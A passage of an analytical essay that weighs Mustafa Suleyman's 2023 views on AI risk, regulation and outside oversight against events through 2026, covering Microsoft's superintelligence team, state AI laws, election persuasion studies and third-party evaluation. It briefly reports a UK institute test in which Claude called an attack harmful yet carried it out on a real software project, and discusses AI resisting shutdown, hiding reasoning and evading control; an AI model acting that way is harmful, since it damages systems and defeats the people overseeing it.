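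Inflection therefore probably did little to speed up the race. Its departure didn't visibly slow anyone down, which fits Suleyman's argument. But this is a poor test, because Inflection was behind the leaders and its people kept building AI at a much richer company.

Suleyman also thought that people exaggerated how expensive training would become. He said a single run costing $10 billion was at least five years away. Wiblin wondered whether people were confusing growth in compute with growth in cost. Suleyman agreed that this might be part of it, but said each generation of chips gave only two to three times as much computing for the money. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, Inflection's six-month run would have cost about $190 million. Spending $10 billion in the same time would have taken more than a million H100s, so he had good reason to be sceptical in 2023. His five years end in September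 2028, and the forecast is still open because companies rarely publish the cost of a single run and the billions they spend on data centres pay for much else.

### Superintelligence at Microsoft

In 2023 Suleyman said of Inflection, "We're not an AGI company; we're not trying to build a superintelligence." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks.) In November 2025 Microsoft put him in charge of a new superintelligence team. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the move as an attempt to catch up in an expensive and crowded race.

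Suleyman rejects the word "race" because, according to the *Moonshots* notes, he thinks it implies that one side must lose, whereas the technology spreads everywhere at once. But Microsoft is plainly competing. By August 2026 Ali Farhadi was leading the superintelligence team, and *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reported that the team's long-term mission was to make the company self-sufficient in frontier models.

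Suleyman calls his goal humanist superintelligence, meaning very capable AI that stays under human control and works for people. In an interview with Bloomberg (2025), he described ordinary superintelligence as a system that can outperform all humans combined at every task, and said it was very uncertain how anyone would contain one. He said Microsoft would not continue developing a system that might "run away from us" until the company could prove the system would remain safe.

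This promise differs from the one he made to Wiblin. In 2023 he said he would step back from two abilities, autonomy and recursive self-improvement, when necessary. Outsiders could at least have checked whether a company was working on them. Microsoft now puts AI agents on Windows computers, so it has not stayed away from autonomy entirely. The newer promise depends on whether Microsoft believes it can keep a system safe, which is much harder for outsiders to check.

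Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft unveiled in September 2026, gave more detail about how Microsoft wants its models to behave (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It sets out a chain of command and forbids models to resist being shut down or to hide their reasoning. *THE Journal* reported that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, so a model should fail at a job if the only way to succeed is to get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

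These rules are sensible, but writing a rule is easier than training a model to follow it. In the UK institute's test, Claude could describe the attack as harmful and still carry it out. A code for models also doesn't settle Wiblin's question of whether a company should build the next model at all.

Suleyman has since answered that more directly. On 30 November 2026 he told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", and that companies should then "stop entirely", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). But in an essay for interest.co.nz, he wrote that no one yet has reassuring answers about how to contain or align these systems. Together, the two statements seem to call for stopping now. He could reply that a problem nobody has solved yet may still be solvable, and that Microsoft can keep working while it looks for an answer. But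 then he needs to say what result would convince him that the problem can't be solved, which he hasn't done.

Suleyman may not have long to decide. *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he expects models to exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest. In 2023 he used "anthropomorphism" as a reason to discount the danger of losing control of AI. In September 2026 he warned of a "silicon species" that could rival humans, in the words of Euronews' *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026). *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) adds that he thinks Anthropic's way of training Claude could make AI impossible to control. He still insists that AI models are not conscious, but he now treats making AI humanlike as a source of the danger.

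Suleyman is less comfortable with numbers than when he gave Wiblin his "nontrivial" estimate of existential risk. When Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity above 10 per cent, Suleyman told Herrera that this was "not really a helpful frame".

### Staying inside or leaving

The remaining argument is that people who worry about AI should help build it. Suleyman told Wiblin that safety researchers who lack the newest models and the money to experiment with them will always be a couple of years behind. He also said signing the White House commitments had given Inflection a place "at the table", where it could put safety first in the discussion.

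His own company, Inflection, is not a strong example. It had about 40 people and had published nothing on its alignment methods. When Wiblin asked how it would help with the threats in the book, Suleyman said that most of them were for governments to deal with. He offered its chatbot, Pi, as proof that safety was possible, and claimed that no known trick could get it to break its rules. He also said that Pi didn't write code, a claim that the listener who replied online called easy to disprove. Deliberately limiting what a product can do is a reasonable way to make it safer, but he has not taken that approach at Microsoft. As for having a seat at the table, six other companies signed the same commitments, and he didn't mention anything that Inflection had changed in them.

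Useful safety research doesn't always need a frontier model either. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, used fairly small models to show how much filtering can do.

Karnofsky's case for working inside is stronger because he says what a competitive company can do that others can't. It can find safety measures that cost very little and show that it can use them without falling behind, and its rivals may then copy them. He compares this to the campaign for cage-free eggs, in which activists got much further by pressing companies for cheap improvements than by trying to change the law. He also thinks outside groups can do just as much good, and AI can't become really safe without government rules.

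In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, gave the opposite advice in his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A month earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned and warned publicly that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan to slow AI development. Coxon's resignation may not have caused his plan, but it shows that people who leave can still get attention.

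Whether an employee can justify joining the race depends on the job. Someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour may be hard to replace, while someone who mainly makes them more capable speeds up the race, whatever their motives. Suleyman, by contrast, decided in 2022 to start a new competitor, with more than a billion dollars to spend on chips and researchers. To justify that, he would have needed a much larger benefit to safety than a worried engineer who takes a job at an existing laboratory.

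## What did he want governments and outside reviewers to do?

On 21 July 2023, six weeks before the interview came out, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises at the White House. They said they would have insiders and outsiders test new models before release, tell governments and each other about risks, guard unreleased weights against theft, and make it easier for third parties to report security flaws. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

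The agreement set no penalties, and its promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then available. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later scored the 16 companies that eventually signed. Based on public evidence, the companies averaged a little over half the available marks overall and 17 per cent for protecting model weights. Some may protect their weights well and say little about it, but outsiders can't tell.

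Wiblin asked which of the eight White House commitments should become compulsory in the United States and Britain. Suleyman said some of them should, then named three rules: companies should disclose a model's size, test whether it can help with biological weapons, and keep it out of election campaigns. Of these, the White House commitments cover only the biological weapons testing.

### Scale audits

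The first item on his list was a scale audit, in which someone outside the company checks how large its latest model is. He thought companies should be "straight" about this, and wanted Google DeepMind to declare how many operations it had used to train Gemini. Size is fairly easy to check, because an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. The main objection is that size is a poor guide to danger.

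Governments did adopt the size of training runs as a test, mostly to decide which companies a law covers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The run that Suleyman described to Wiblin, at roughly 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, would have just passed the general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

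The main rules now look like this:

| Rule | Who is covered | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ operations, and others the European Commission picks out | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce serious risks | In force; the Commission has had power to fine since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
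| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Register with the state; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers, with audits for those above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit | Starts on 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Models that reach a secret standard of cyber ability | Give the government access for up to 30 days before release | Voluntary |

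Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the statute that sets the New York threshold. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state can fine a company as much as $1 million the first time it breaks the law, and as much as $3 million after that. Those fines are small for a company with revenue above $500 million.

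None of the American laws provides for inspectors to check how large a model is. The EU comes closest to Suleyman's idea, because developers must record their training compute in documents that the Commission can demand. But Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that outscores the original GPT-4, falls below even the EU's compute threshold, so the Commission would have to single it out on other grounds.

The June 2026 order drops size as a criterion. Instead, the National Security Agency and two other agencies will build a classified test to decide which models the order covers, Tom's Hardware reported. That is a better way to find dangerous models, but companies can decline to take part. The United States still had no general federal law on private AI systems on 4 November, according to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). The White House had asked Congress in March to override state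 laws it considers burdensome, but CPO Magazine noted after the June order that the proposal had not become law. Until it does, the three states will in practice set the national standard because the big developers operate in all of them, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Help with weapons

Suleyman's second rule was a framework for harmful abilities, such as coaching someone through making an ordinary bomb or a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. He said these abilities were "pretty easy to document" and that a model should not make it any easier for people without specialist knowledge to build such weapons.

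A bomb recipe is easy to recognise, but coaching someone to build a weapon is harder to identify because a student or a vaccine researcher may ask the same questions as a would-be attacker. Any good chemistry tutor also makes building a weapon slightly easier, so a workable rule needs to specify how much help is allowed.

The state laws set that level very high. According to Bot Mutiny, New York's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Most ordinary bombs would fall below that level. The laws also leave the details to the companies. Illinois requires developers to explain how they manage these risks and then pay an auditor to check that they have complied with "their own standards", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and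 Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it.

New York nearly went further. In June 2025 its legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden companies to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign omitted this ban. European law does require developers of the largest models to reduce serious risks, and the Commission's code of practice lists these weapons among those risks.

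So the duty to have a plan is now partly law, but companies still mostly decide what their chatbots will refuse to explain. For example, in May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make such a weapon. At the federal level, companies can have their models tested for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces to the Biden administration.

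### Keeping chatbots out of elections

Third, Suleyman wanted AI models to stay out of politics. He didn't think users should be able to ask Pi, Inflection's chatbot, whom it would vote for, or even how two candidates differ. He accepted that this would deprive people of accurate and useful information, but preferred to "take it all off the table". Wiblin suggested restoring some of it once companies knew how to do so safely, and mentioned that Twitter had simplified things for itself by banning election advertising. By the time the episode came out, Twitter, now called X, had dropped that ban.

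There is now good evidence that the risk is real. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. Each participant rated the candidates on a 100-point scale, talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of them, then rated them again. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect researchers had measured for political advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

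Researchers had recruited these people to talk about politics. A campaign would first have to get voters to start the conversation, so the effect on a real election would probably be smaller.

Some companies took up part of Suleyman's idea. In January 2024 OpenAI told developers not to use its models to build applications for political campaigning, and a month later Inflection and 19 other companies agreed to work against deceptive AI content in elections. The EU classes AI systems designed to influence votes as high-risk. This doesn't ban them, and the duties it will impose don't yet apply.

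A ban in terms of service would forbid a campaign to do what Lin and colleagues did, but it wouldn't stop a campaign that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain and found that extra training could make a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. The ban also wouldn't bind the company that owns a popular chatbot, which can reach far more voters than any customer and could slant the answers itself.

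Persuasion is also hard to separate from information. The chatbots in Lin and colleagues' study worked mainly by offering facts and evidence, some of it false, and were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Suleyman's complete refusal solves this problem only by also turning away voters who want to know what the candidates propose. Barring campaigns from using the models while letting voters ask questions seems the better compromise.

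### The British summit

Suleyman hoped the British summit would start turning the voluntary promises into legislation, beginning with audits and the sharing of good practice between companies. He also wanted companies to tell each other privately about security flaws, with about 60 days to fix them before the public found out. He left this off his list of laws because he thought it would be complicated to legislate.

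The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Several governments and companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release, and Yoshua Bengio began work on an international scientific report. Britain also set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The institute ran the hacking exercise in which Claude attacked a real software project.

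The summit therefore produced a capable public tester, which Suleyman had not asked for, but not the legislation he wanted. In October 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was still asking for global safety rules led by Britain. He told the BBC that "your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI" (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*).

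### Outside oversight at DeepMind and Google

Suleyman had tried to bring in outsiders long before governments took an interest. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale. Google never published a list of the board's members, so the public couldn't judge whether it worked.

DeepMind's founders then tried to turn the company into what Suleyman called a "global interest company". It would have been a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form without shareholders that many charities use. Its charter would have set out an ethics and safety mission, required it to consider everyone affected by its decisions, and let it spend much of its income on scientific and social projects.

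Google spent two years preparing an outside council on AI ethics. Suleyman admitted that the council could not block a technology and would have seen only what the company chose to show it, but he considered it a first step. Google announced the members on 26 March 2019, including Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Suleyman described her past remarks about gay and transgender people as quite serious. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had met.

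His account to Wiblin doesn't match reports from the time. He remembered nine members, three of whom resigned before James did. Google had named eight. Only Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, publicly resigned, and James was still a member when Google dissolved the council. Suleyman also blamed people on Twitter and campaigners at universities, but more than 2,000 Google employees had signed a petition against James. The episode is therefore more about what a company's staff will accept than about outside pressure.

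Suleyman said the collapse made Alphabet, Google's parent company, wary of an independent DeepMind. It may well have, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the two sides had kept negotiating until that spring. Alphabet also had a commercial reason to keep control of a laboratory it had paid for. Suleyman's broader explanation, that "power doesn't want" oversight, fits the evidence better than a week of criticism on Twitter does.

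A smaller attempt at oversight had gone better. In 2016 Suleyman's health division at DeepMind appointed independent reviewers. They could commission their own investigations, and they published two annual reports. The panel ended after Google took over the division. In both cases, outsiders had influence only as long as the company wanted them there.

Wiblin said the council suggested that Google's staff would be unlikely to share power with the general public in poorer countries. The staff would not accept an American conservative as an adviser, and many people in those countries hold views that the staff would find even more offensive. Suleyman agreed, and pointed out that about 30 per cent of Americans wanted abortion to be illegal. He said he was "really stuck" when asked for a realistic next step.

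Wiblin was right that representation means giving influence to people one dislikes, but choosing a well-known political figure is probably the most provocative way to do it. In October 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. Nobody had to defend the choice of any particular participant. However, the public was consulted without being given any power, because Anthropic still decided what to do with the answers.

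### Who should do the checking

Suleyman had discussed with people at Stanford and elsewhere whether academics could examine companies' models by auditing or red teaming them (deliberately trying to make a model do harm). He worried that doctoral students and young researchers would learn a company's secrets and then take a job with a competitor.

He preferred commercial security testers, consultants companies pay to break into their systems. He had recently discussed this with Jen Easterly, then head of the US cybersecurity agency. Such firms have security clearances and would lose their business if they leaked secrets, but they can still say publicly whether a company meets a standard.

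The weakness is that the company pays the testers. Testers who depend on repeat business have a reason to keep the company's secrets, but also to avoid giving it a failing result. Breaking into a network also takes different skills from judging whether a chatbot could guide someone through making a pathogen.

The third model was Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival. He visited DeepMind almost every week for years. Suleyman liked having him there but doubted it made much practical difference. Ord isn't an engineer, and as Wiblin said, they needed "more than one guy".

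Lawmakers have since tried versions of the first two, with commercial auditors in Illinois and academics in New York. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor and give it all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Another firm, Latham & Watkins, found no equivalent duty in California or New York. 張 reports that a new centre at Binghamton University will draw on more than 80 researchers to evaluate advanced models and help New York State review companies' safety frameworks.

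Suleyman's list left out government testers and specialist non-profits. The British institute has no commercial reason to please a developer, although it still depends on companies for early access. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research (listed in Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *When The Chips Are Down*). Either seems a better judge of dangerous abilities than an ordinary security consultant.

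### How to persuade officials

Suleyman advised anyone trying to interest a government in AI risk to talk about misuse. He found security officials much more sober than people in Silicon Valley, who disliked anything that sounded pessimistic. He had framed his book around the stability of the nation-state because people of most political views want to preserve it.

He thought the "obsession with superintelligence" had distracted from the debate or even harmed it. Officials who had barely heard of AGI knew the paperclip thought experiment, in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. These officials concluded that the whole subject was speculation and none of their business.

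Wiblin replied that the past year's progress had made superintelligence much easier to discuss, because people could imagine ten more years like it. Suleyman agreed completely, though he thought such talk had been premature in 2020.

Events since then support both of them. The Trump administration had dropped Biden's testing rules, but News Times (2026) reports that it changed course after Anthropic showed senior officials its Claude Mythos Preview model, which had exposed weaknesses in software. Suleyman had recommended talking about concrete security problems like this one. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly blames language that sounded like religion or science fiction for a political backlash against worries about AI.

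But how people describe a danger also affects the rules they get. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the secret test in the June 2026 order will measure "advanced cyber capabilities". The test could therefore miss a model that is dangerous in other ways. New York's law, by contrast, lists "evading the control" of a developer or user among its catastrophic risks. As Wiblin thought, legislators can now discuss loss of control without dismissing it.

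Suleyman has changed his own language too. The News International's *Microsoft warns AI could become a rival ‘silicon species’* (2026) describes his September 2026 warning about an AI able to set its own goals, earn money and own assets. He also argued against treating AI models as if they had rights or interests of their own, according to Eastern Eye's *AI Could Become a ‘New Silicon Species’, Says Mustafa Suleyman* (2026). The headline of TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic* quotes him on a "catastrophic threat to human civilization".

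This sounds more like the paperclip talk than like his advice to Wiblin. He could fairly say that the technology has changed, and that a law could at least forbid AI from earning money and owning assets. But "silicon species" is the kind of phrase he once thought made officials stop listening. Trump dismissed AI doomsday scenarios as exaggerated that same month, which was discouraging, though he was reacting to a wider wave of warnings.

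### Disclosure in 2026

Suleyman still favours regulation. In September 2026 he said people shouldn't automatically see it as a bad thing, and he praised OpenAI for disclosing a safety incident (Gao, *Microsoft AI chief says regulation is not a bad thing*, 2026). He also told CNN that worry about China's progress was no reason to oppose guardrails (新浪网, *微软AI负责人苏莱曼：美国不应该以中国AI发展太快为理由反对监管*, 2026).

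He told Herrera that his main request is now for companies to disclose to "responsible third parties" what their models can do. This improves on the scale audit because it covers abilities directly. It may also carry less legal risk than an agreement to slow down, because a company can open its models to an evaluator without agreeing anything with a competitor. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg refused to join the other companies' effort to pace development, citing liability and competition, and that plaintiffs are now using the same argument in an antitrust suit against four of his rivals.

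Amodei had just promised to give independent evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, on the same terms as employees, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Suleyman told Herrera that laboratories had been suggesting this for years, but that companies would still have to find a neutral third party, decide what an embedded evaluator would do, set a starting date, and settle the details with regulators.

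Finding a neutral evaluator is the hardest of these, and his own answer from 2023, a consultant paid by the company, doesn't solve it. Microsoft could settle much of the rest itself by naming an evaluator and a date. It has already submitted models for voluntary federal security testing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Companies still resist letting a bad result stop a release. 張 reports that at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not promise to hold back a model that had failed independent safety tests.
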